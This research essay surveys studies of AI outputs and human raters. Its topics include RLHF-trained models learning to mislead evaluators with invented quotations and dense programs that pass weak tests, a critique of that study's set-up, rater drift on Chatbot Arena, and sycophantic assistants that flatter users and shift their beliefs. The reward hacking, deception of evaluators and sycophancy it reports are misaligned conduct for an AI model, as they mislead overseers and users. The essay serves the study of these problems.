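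The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the evaluator caught the error in the initial model's program, which passed 58.3% of the tests in the answer key, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The initial model had put the faulty step in a clearly separated function, where it was easy to see. The trained model's program was a tangle of nested loops and conditions, so the evaluator relied on tests instead of reading it.

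The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and generally more complicated logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

For APPS, there is direct evidence that the blind spot existed before training. Evaluators in the pilot study already relied on a few simple tests, and the researchers built the training reward to imitate that habit. Training then produced programs that did well on simple tests and poorly on the rest. The evidence for QuALITY is less direct, but evaluators already accepted more than 40% of the initial model's wrong answers on questions that the trained model also got wrong.

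The researchers also trained models on the true reward and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. How much more convincing reinforcement learning makes a model's errors therefore depends on the reward.

But approval barely rose for these models, and in some cases it fell. The QuALITY model had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it well, and its explanations often left evaluators unsure. The evaluators evidently relied heavily on the quality of the argument, which can lead them to reject a right answer as well as accept a wrong one.

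Wen and colleagues hoped that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, might catch errors the evaluators missed. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. On the APPS model trained with RLHF, a similar probe did little better than guessing.

### The missing stories

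Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the study's training set-up was badly flawed. They had planned to build on the study but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model supplied with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time. They searched the code for the cause and found two problems with the QuALITY training.

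The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

A model in this position can do little better than guess, and inventing a quotation doesn't lower its reward. Wen and colleagues took the rise in correctness under the true reward as a sign that their training worked properly. But that check could not have exposed the second problem, because the true reward compares the answer with a key without using the story.

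Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at around 50%.

They also tried the newer model with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text had prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy did not fall as the training score rose, whereas it had fallen when they ran the original code. They take this to mean that the reward hacking had disappeared, but that conclusion depends on defining reward hacking as a rising score with falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues required only a rising score with no real improvement, which is compatible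 with accuracy near chance. It is also difficult to blame the missing text for the whole original pattern, since removing the text again did not make accuracy fall.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the model that used the task-specific reward, although they found that its reward model had also been trained without the stories. In smaller checks on APPS, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be another explanation for why evaluators found the programs so hard to read.

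We would need a new human study to know how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are. Suppose evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, as in the original task-specific set-up. At 49% accuracy before training, wrong answers that evaluators approved would make up 0.51 × 41%, or about 21%, of all outputs. At 72% accuracy after training, they would make up 0.28 × 65%, or about 18%. Evaluators would approve fewer wrong answers overall, even though each one was more likely to fool them.

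The version of the critique posted in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They wrote that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long article. They described the work as a model organism, a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They maintained that it shows unintended deception, but accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable.

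The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. An evaluator with three minutes and the passage can check at least one quotation against it, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The training therefore rewarded invented evidence more freely than the study's own evaluators would have. The original paper also presented its set-up as ordinary practice, in contrast to earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited.

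The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs, at least on QuALITY, but it weakens the human results much less. The evaluators had the full passage, and they accepted more wrong answers when the trained model argued for them, however the model had learned to argue that way. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects a standard system.

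### Faulty answer keys and short deadlines

A gold label can be wrong too. The readers who set the QuALITY answers may have misread a passage, and a program can pass all its APPS tests and still contain a bug. If the gold label marks a correct answer as wrong, an evaluator who approves that answer will be counted as fooled.

Mistakes in the answer key are very unlikely to explain the QuALITY result. Both models had chosen the same answer on the questions used for the false positive rate, so any mistake in the key affected both equally. A mislabelled question could widen the difference only if the trained model argued better for an answer that was actually right. Even if the trained model convinced every evaluator on those questions and the initial model convinced none, 24% of the questions would have to be mislabelled to produce a 24-point rise. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the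 full stories, it agreed with the key more than 90% of the time.

The three-minute time limit matters more, because a 3,700-word passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Evaluators therefore have to skim it or search for the relevant part. Real annotators often have little time as well, but the false positive rates are for people working under this particular limit. The same people might catch most of the invented quotations if they had half an hour.

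More time may not make raters more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found almost no correlation between how long people spent checking claims and how accurate they were (r = 0.10). Among people who were shown a language model's explanation, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (r = −0.54). But participants chose how long to spend, and they may have taken longer on difficult claims. To measure the effect of time, a researcher would have to randomly assign people different time limits for judging the same outputs. If the trained model's advantage shrank as the limit grew, raters' haste would be part of the blind spot.

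### Changing one feature at random

Comparing outputs from before and after training can show that the later ones are more convincing, but the outputs differ in many ways. A more direct way to confirm a blind spot is to randomly vary one feature that doesn't affect whether an answer is correct and see whether it makes people miss more errors. This test doesn't require RLHF, and if each rater sees a mixture of versions, a general change in the rater affects every version.

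Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did an early version of this with assertiveness. They used hidden instructions to make five language models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves, about 60 answers in each style. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

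| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Authoritative answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. If everything they marked was a real error, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers and about one in eleven in authoritative ones.

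However, the experiment did not isolate tone, because each model wrote a new answer for each style. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so there was less to get wrong. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

They found preliminary evidence that training exploits this weakness. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but the models also differed in many other respects.

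*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) kept the answer fixed and varied only the explanation. In the second experiment, 179 people estimated the probability that a language model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was right. Each answer had nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each participant saw only one version of any question, and each version appeared about equally often across participants.

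People gave answers higher probabilities when the model said it was sure. They also gave higher probabilities with short explanations than with none, and higher still with long ones. To find out whether the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favoured no real difference between the two. Long explanations must therefore have raised people's confidence in wrong answers about as much as in right ones.

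This is close to the comparison on QuALITY, where both models had chosen the same wrong answer and only the arguments differed. Here no model had been trained to persuade anybody, so the participants already had the weakness. But they had few ways to check, because most lacked expertise in the multiple-choice subjects and the researchers told those answering trivia questions not to look anything up.

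People often fail to check even when checking is easy. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each reply. Some replies had no citations, some had relevant ones, and some had citations taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted replies with random citations less than those with relevant ones, but more than those with none. They could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but did so for fewer than 10% of the replies with citations. When they did check random citations, they trusted the reply no more than one without citations.

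The last result does not prove that checking removed the effect, because the people who checked may have been more suspicious to begin with. Ding and colleagues also had no gold label for the replies, so they measured misplaced trust in citations, not a false positive rate. Each participant stayed in one group for ten questions, so someone who kept seeing citations might have come to trust the chatbot more in general, which would be rater change. Comparing only the first reply each person rated would avoid this.

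An experiment can vary a text's label without changing the text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how people judge comments, with and without logical fallacies, when they are attributed to a human, an AI system or a combination of the two. In the control condition, people were less confident when judging fallacious comments than sound ones. This difference was not statistically significant under the other labels. That does not by itself show that the labels reduced the difference, because a difference can fall short of significance in one group without being reliably smaller than in another.

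Raters may also reward a surface feature because they like it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight than any other feature in people's ratings of AI responses. It carried less weight among people who had asked for shorter responses more often than longer ones in their other conversations. Some of the reward for length therefore reflects what people want, and a model that pleases someone who likes detail by giving a long answer is not exploiting an error. A gold label helps separate preference from error, because liking detail gives no one a reason to believe that a wrong answer is right.

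The same method would work on the QuALITY arguments. A researcher could take the trained model's arguments for wrong answers, remove the invented quotations from a random half, and show all the arguments to new evaluators. The fall in the false positive rate would show how much of the model's advantage depended on evaluators not checking quotations.

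## The same item judged again: Chatbot Arena votes and scientists' ratings

Wen and colleagues varied the outputs and drew their raters from the same pool. An anchor item instead stays the same from one rating to the next, so a lasting shift in its ratings must come from the raters or from the conditions in which they judge.

### How an anchor item works

A simple way to write a rating of an unchanged item at time t is

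Rating(t) = value of the item + effect of the rater's state at t + noise at t

Subtracting the first rating from the second removes the item's value, which is the same both times. This leaves the change in the rater's state plus the difference in noise, and the noise mostly averages out over many raters and items.

Researchers therefore need to measure both how far an anchor item's average rating moved and how closely each person's repeated ratings of it agree. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time. One kept 61 of the 80 labels and switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so the labels were noisy but showed no drift towards "annoying". The other kept 67 labels and switched to "annoying" twice and never away from it, which is too few changes to reveal a trend.

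Even a clear shift in ratings has several possible causes. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator re-rated some images after six months and had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. The cause could be practice or six months of seeing better images elsewhere.

To estimate how a particular model affected ratings, a researcher needs a second group that rates the same anchor items at the same times without using the model. If the average score rises from 5.0 to 5.8 among people who used the model and from 5.0 to 5.5 among people who did not, the model's estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points. Neither of the two main anchor studies had such a group, so they show how ratings drift but not how much one model contributes.

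### Harsher votes on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of unchanged models, which were either dated versions that a company had fixed or models with published weights.

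Their main calculation gives each pair its own starting level and looks for a common trend:

Chance of a "both are bad" vote = level for that pair + β × months since May 2023

The level for each pair accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how votes on the same two models changed. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average share of 17.1%. A simpler check gave a similar answer. In all 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

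Chen and colleagues also looked for the rise within individual voters and among newcomers:

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 points | 0.18 |
| Votes by the same voter, active for at least a month | 1.90 points | 0.13 |
| Votes by the same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points | 0.68 |
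| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points | 0.13 |

The rise remained when each voter was compared with themselves, so stricter people replacing more lenient ones cannot have been the only cause. The estimate for the same voter on the same pair is the least precise because it rests on only 11,642 votes.

The models stayed the same, but voters kept writing new prompts and the models wrote new answers, so the questions may have become harder over time. The data omit the text but include each prompt's language and seven tags, assigned by a language model, for features such as complexity. With controls for prompt content, the trend was almost unchanged at 1.63 points a month. Among easy English prompts in single-turn conversations, it was 1.30. Harder questions that the tags missed could still explain some of the rise, and only a fixed set of prompts and answers would rule this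 out.

Changes to the website are another possible cause. When the researchers allowed the level to jump at each change to the voting page, the estimated trend ranged from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how many changes they counted. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than its rate.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but voters went on choosing between answers much as before. The stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, and this share showed no upward or downward trend (0.00 points a month). The share was less steady in 2023, when it fell during the first few months, but there were few votes then.

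Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept. Then

"Both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise the voter picks the answer with the higher q. If the answers have qualities of 6 and 4, a voter with a threshold of 5 votes for the first one. A voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, although the first still seems better.

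Under this model, the ranking can stay the same but doesn't have to. Suppose that in 100 votes the stronger model wins 55, the weaker one wins 28 and voters reject both answers in 17. The stronger model has won 66% of the 83 decisive votes. Voters then become stricter and reject both answers in 12 more cases. If the stronger model would have won eight of those 12 and the weaker one four, the score becomes 47 to 24 and the stronger model's share is still 66%. If the stronger model would have won all 12, its share falls to 61%. The Arena result suggests that the comparisons that dropped out were much like those that remained.

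Voters can also become more likely to choose "both are bad" because they read more carefully and notice more flaws, which lowers q and leaves r unchanged. This has different consequences for blind spots than a higher threshold does. A voter with a higher threshold rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones, whereas a more careful reader should mainly reject more wrong ones. Arena votes can't distinguish the two explanations without a gold label.

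The same reasoning applies to reward models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score of an answer depend on the rater's state s, so that the chance of preferring y to y′ is σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)). If a new state lowers every answer's score by the same amount c, then c disappears from the difference:

σ((r(x, y) − c) − (r(x, y′) − c)) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

A general rise in strictness can therefore affect a reward model trained on thumbs-up clicks, but not one trained on comparisons. A new belief about a particular subject can affect both. The man who came to believe that antibiotics cure colds would also switch his choice between an answer that recommends them and one that doesn't. A researcher could look for such a change using anchor pairs in which one answer depends on the belief, because the effect of general strictness would largely cancel out while the effect of the belief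 would remain.

### Newcomers had already changed

By August 2024, someone casting a first recorded vote on Arena was 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than a newcomer judging the same pair in May 2023. These voters had no earlier record on Arena, so they probably formed their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using other chatbots. This matters for any study that compares fresh raters with exposed ones, because a rater who is new to the model under study may already have used many others.

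Fresh and exposed raters therefore have to judge at the same time. Suppose a company tests fresh raters in January and exposed raters in April. At the rate seen on Arena, rising standards would add about five percentage points to the share of answers rejected over those three months. If the company's model had meanwhile persuaded its users to accept more answers, lowering that share by five points, the two changes would cancel out and the company would find no effect.

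If a model is popular, people recruited as fresh raters may also have used it already. If exposure raises approval by six points but half of the fresh raters have had the same exposure, the measured difference is only three points. Asking recruits which AI products they use would help, although they may not know which model is behind each one.

Arena identifies voters by network address, so several colleagues in one office can be recorded as one voter, and someone who votes at home and later at a library can be recorded as two. Some first recorded votes therefore come from experienced voters. People who started voting later may also have differed from those who started early. These problems weaken the comparisons between newcomers more than the overall trend, which does not depend on knowing who voted.

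Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes on their own pairs, averaging 1.40 points a month. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from pairs that did not include the model in question and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. Because votes on other models predict the rise so well, it can't be explained by anything peculiar to one of the judged models.

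This does not identify the cause of the drift. General progress in AI, or one very popular assistant that people used elsewhere, may have raised their expectations. Arena did not record what voters used outside the site, and the average strength of its models tracked the date almost exactly, so the data cannot separate the effect of progress from that of anything else that grew over those months. A brief contrast effect is unlikely, since people who had just seen a strong model did not judge the next pair more harshly. The drift would count as rater change only if exposure to models' outputs caused it, which is plausible but unproven. The drift also lowered approval, so it is not evidence that models won approval by changing people.

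### One research idea, rated twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen used an anchor item to check whether an AI system had really improved. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. Six came from an AI system. The seventh, the control idea, came from a published paper close to the researcher's field and was the same both times. All seven had the same format, and the participants did not know that one would appear again.

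Between the two rounds, the team tuned the part of the system that scored ideas, using first-round ratings from 41 faculty members, 21 of whom were among the final 63 participants. The system then chose six ideas for each person's second round from the same pool of 100 as before, so the tuning could improve the choice of ideas but not the ideas themselves.

The overall quality score of the AI ideas, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.29 points. A study without an anchor might have stopped there and reported an improvement. But the control idea had risen by 0.44 points with no change to its text. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the control idea from the same person's change on the AI ideas:

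Corrected gain = (AI second − AI first) − (control second − control first)

The average was −0.156 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454, so the apparent gain had disappeared.

The corrected gain may not have been zero, however, because the interval includes a substantial loss as well as a gain of 0.45 points, which is larger than the uncorrected gain. The correction is imprecise because it relies on one control idea per person, and people did not score that idea very consistently. The reliability of their scores was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everybody gave the same score twice. A single researcher's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

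The drift was not statistically significant either. Its confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01 (p = 0.121), and the result depended on which outliers the analysis excluded. Removing one person reduced the shift to 0.31, while a stricter rule that removed three raised it to 0.48 and made it significant. Based on the published effect size, a study would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.44 points. The title's claim that scientific judgment drifts is therefore stronger than the evidence for an average shift, though there is much better evidence that the same person's ratings vary.

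Some of the AI ideas were also repeated, which allows a rough check on the correction. On average, 2.78 of each person's six ideas appeared in both rounds. Among the ideas that appeared only once, those in the second round scored 0.57 points higher than those in the first, or 0.12 after correction (p = 0.703). These ideas made up a little over half of the total, and the AI ideas as a whole rose by only 0.29, so the repeated ones must have hardly changed. This is approximate because the amount of overlap varied from person to person, but it suggests that the 0.44-point rise may have been specific to the control ideas. If so, subtracting it from the AI ideas' scores would correct too much.

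People rated the human-written ideas considerably higher than the AI ones, and a good human idea may have looked even better after a round of AI ideas, which could explain such a difference. The system's outputs would then have changed the raters, but in a way that raised the score of the control idea and not those of the AI ideas. The correction assumes that any drift affects both equally. A group that rated the control idea twice without seeing AI ideas would have helped to test this.

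The team tested whether familiarity with the survey raised scores. A separate group of 24 people rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, six of them from the AI system. Their scores rose by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −0.24 to 0.51, so the test cannot rule out that familiarity explains the full 0.44-point difference.

### Whether there was a judgment to change

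Drift is easiest to interpret when a rater already had a settled opinion. Wu tested this indirectly by studying choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for the opposite one. Fifty participants each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. They then had to explain their choice for ten of the pairs, while the screen showed only one answer, labeled as the one they had selected. For four of those ten pairs, the screen showed the answer they had rejected.

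Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants did not point out any. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants who missed a swap may still have had a preference. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen, so criticising the answer was not enough. Some participants gave explanations that fitted their original choice rather than the answer shown, which suggests that they remembered that choice to some extent. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine did not object during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

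Wu also did not ask people to judge the swapped pairs again. Someone could have a stable preference and trust the page to show the right answer. A follow-up could present each pair a second time and check whether people reversed their choice more often after a swap than after an honest explanation page. Earlier studies that Wu describes suggest they would. Secretly swapping people's choices of faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. A rating interface that asks people to defend their choices could therefore change their preferences independently of the model.

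Repeated ratings test stability more directly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases in which a person rated the same prompt and answer more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The paper attributes 25 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the content, such as a routine greeting, gave the person no reason to prefer any particular score, and another 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot. One annotator, for example, gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

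The 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own reading to classify each case. But the two categories matter when choosing anchor items. A greeting is a poor anchor because its ratings can swing without any change in the rater. An answer that people can see in two ways is more useful, but a model could change the answer's rating by drawing attention to one view, without giving anyone a new belief.

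Comparisons can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their choices were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first found one answer only slightly better that the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference. Anchor pairs can cancel out a shared change in strictness, but close pairs still need many raters.

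### Practice and fatigue

Ratings can also change because people get better at the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written by AI and edited by people. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 174 others over the next two weeks. In the last week, they labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

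The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept only 65% of the original labels for a technique. They used the broad label "liking" 25% less and the more specific "labeling" 46% more. They also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and felt more certain. The psychologists and communication experts listed more consequences of the influence, up from 2.3 per dialogue to 3.3, while the parents, teachers and adolescents listed about as many as before.

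The task had no gold labels, so it is harder to say whether the later labels were better. Markiewicz and colleagues found that a language model predicted the labels from the middle two weeks slightly better when given 30 of the later examples than when given 30 of the earlier ones. But the annotators had a session to clarify the task after the first week, so the later labels may have matched the middle ones because people applied the same clarified rules to both, not because either set was more accurate.

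No model was being optimized for these people's approval, yet a third of their labels changed within a month. If they had been rating a chatbot's answers, someone comparing their first and last weeks could easily have attributed the effects of practice to the chatbot. They may also have learned from the material itself, since all five people the researchers interviewed said they had become more critical of AI-generated text.

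Fatigue tends to make judgments less careful. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' average runs of identical consecutive labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the later batches. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply. This fits with annotators paying less attention, although runs would also lengthen if the later texts were more alike.

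A large drop in accuracy within one short session seems to be rare. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines an existing set of labels from 2,571 crowd workers, who each identified 200 simple images. They were right 94.9% of the time on average, and 18 of them had accuracy that fell by more than ten points between the first half and the second. Long magazine passages or computer programs may tire people sooner.

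In a study of a chatbot's influence, a tired rater who approves a wrong answer can look like one the chatbot has persuaded. To separate the two, researchers should have the comparison group do the same amount of rating over the same period, but on outputs from a different source, so that practice and fatigue affect both groups. They can also place the anchor items at random points so that these don't all fall at the end of a session.

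### What an audit would need to record

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to detect the effects of stress on raters, but their arithmetic applies to drift of any kind. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in a changed state, and that state raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the average preference becomes

p̄ = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the preference without the change. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 points, the average moves by three points.

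Raters who work under the same conditions may also change together, which makes estimates less precise than the number of raters suggests. For equal groups of n raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ within the group, the effective number of independent raters is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. These values are invented, but Arena votes have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues allowed for influences that affected all the votes in the same week, the standard error of their main estimate grew from 0.07 to 0.18, which is equivalent to dividing the number of independent votes by between six and seven.

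The audit's most direct prediction is that the longer raters work with distressing material, the more they will prefer unconditionally validating answers. Testing this requires individual rating histories, which only the companies have. The planned pilot will instead use public models to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, so even a successful pilot would not show whether any rater had changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that their hypothesis would be weaker if the labels stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

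A company could use the same rating histories to look for changes in belief. It would have to record which model's outputs each rater saw and when, and to mix a few old items into every new batch. Raters who had seen different models' outputs would then judge the same items in the same week, so the company could compare their ratings without mistaking a general rise in standards for the influence of one model.

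## Sycophantic assistants: ratings and beliefs measured in the same people

A vote on Chatbot Arena records approval, but the site never collected voters' beliefs about the subject of an answer. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured both approval and beliefs. In most of them, people talked to a sycophantic assistant or read its reply, then rated it and reported their own views. Each experiment lasted a single session, so none could detect effects that build up over weeks.

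### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four posts on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to agree with the forum. They wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, then rated on seven-point scales how right their behaviour had been, whether they should apologise or make amends, and how good the reply they had read was.

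The second experiment used the same disputes with 801 people, some of whom were told that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

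These are the differences between people who got a sycophantic reply and people who got a critical one:

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI source | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
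| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

In their messages to the other person, people who had received sycophantic replies were also less likely to apologise or admit fault (50%, compared with 75% of those who had received critical replies).

Both approval and belief therefore depended on which reply people got, but nobody rated the dispute beforehand, and there was no group without advice. In the live chat, people's average belief that they were right works out at about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after flattery. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether flattery raised their belief from 4.2, criticism lowered it from 5.2, or both had an effect. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply as a comparison but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

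It is also unclear why people rated the sycophantic replies higher. They may simply have liked hearing that they were right, a taste they already had. Or the reply may have convinced them that they were right, which made it seem more accurate. Participants answered both questions after reading the reply, so the experiments show that flattery raised both scores relative to criticism, but not whether one increase caused the other.

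The second experiment gives some evidence that ratings can change without beliefs changing. People who thought a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted it more than people who thought an AI system had written it. The supposed source made no significant difference to how right they felt. A warning label that lowers approval may therefore do little to protect people's judgment.

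### Four personas and three policies

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured opinions before and after the conversation. They used hidden instructions to give one model, GPT-5.4-mini, three personas. The objective persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the soft-sycophantic persona to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona never to say the user was wrong. A fourth version, the baseline, had no added instructions.

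In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6%, the soft persona with 44.7% and the hard persona with 8.7%. On ordinary test questions without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the instructions changed how readily the model yielded to the user's challenges rather than its knowledge.

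The researchers then randomly assigned each of 200 people to a persona. Each person discussed three statements: that social media companies should moderate content more strongly, that a four-day working week should become standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, they rated their agreement and their confidence on five-point scales.

After adjustment for other factors, people rated the objective persona 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic personas did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of these. Opinions and confidence changed as follows:

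| Persona | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% of discussions | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The share of discussions that changed an opinion was nearly the same for every persona (p = 0.671), although approval differed by more than half a point. This is possible because approval is a judgment about the conversation rather than the policy being discussed. A woman who supports a plastics ban can still support it after the conversation but be annoyed with an assistant that kept criticizing her reasons. If her beliefs and standards haven't changed, her low rating reflects only the assistant's output.

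Her annoyance might have had more to do with tone than with disagreement. The objective persona was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and to stop once it had made its point, so participants may have disliked a curt manner. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary tone and agreement separately. The policy discussions also had no answer key, and the accuracy test used different questions. The "gap" in the paper's title is not a gold gap, because Naveed and Fain did not measure how often participants approved of something false.

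### What 200 participants could have detected

With about 50 people per persona and three discussions each, every persona had roughly 150 discussions. Suppose that these were all independent and that opinions change in about 37% of them. The standard error of the difference between two personas would then be

√(2 × 0.37 × 0.63 / 150) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. To give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 16 points. For example, one persona would have to change opinions in 37% of discussions and another in 53%. The real threshold is probably higher, because each person's three discussions are not independent and the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

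Counting opinion changes is also a poor way to look for sycophancy's effect, because an assistant that hardens opinions produces the same count as one that softens them equally often. The direction of change did seem to differ here. With the baseline, 28.3% of discussions moved people further from neutral and 9.4% changed their opinion in some other way, compared with 19.0% and 17.1% with the objective persona. The 9.3-point difference in hardening is suggestive at best, since its 95% interval is roughly zero to 19 points even if the discussions are treated as independent.

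The one significant difference in direction was that the objective persona, compared with the baseline, moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the statement. This is hard to interpret, because a supporter who becomes neutral and an opponent who becomes a stronger opponent both count as moving towards disagreement.

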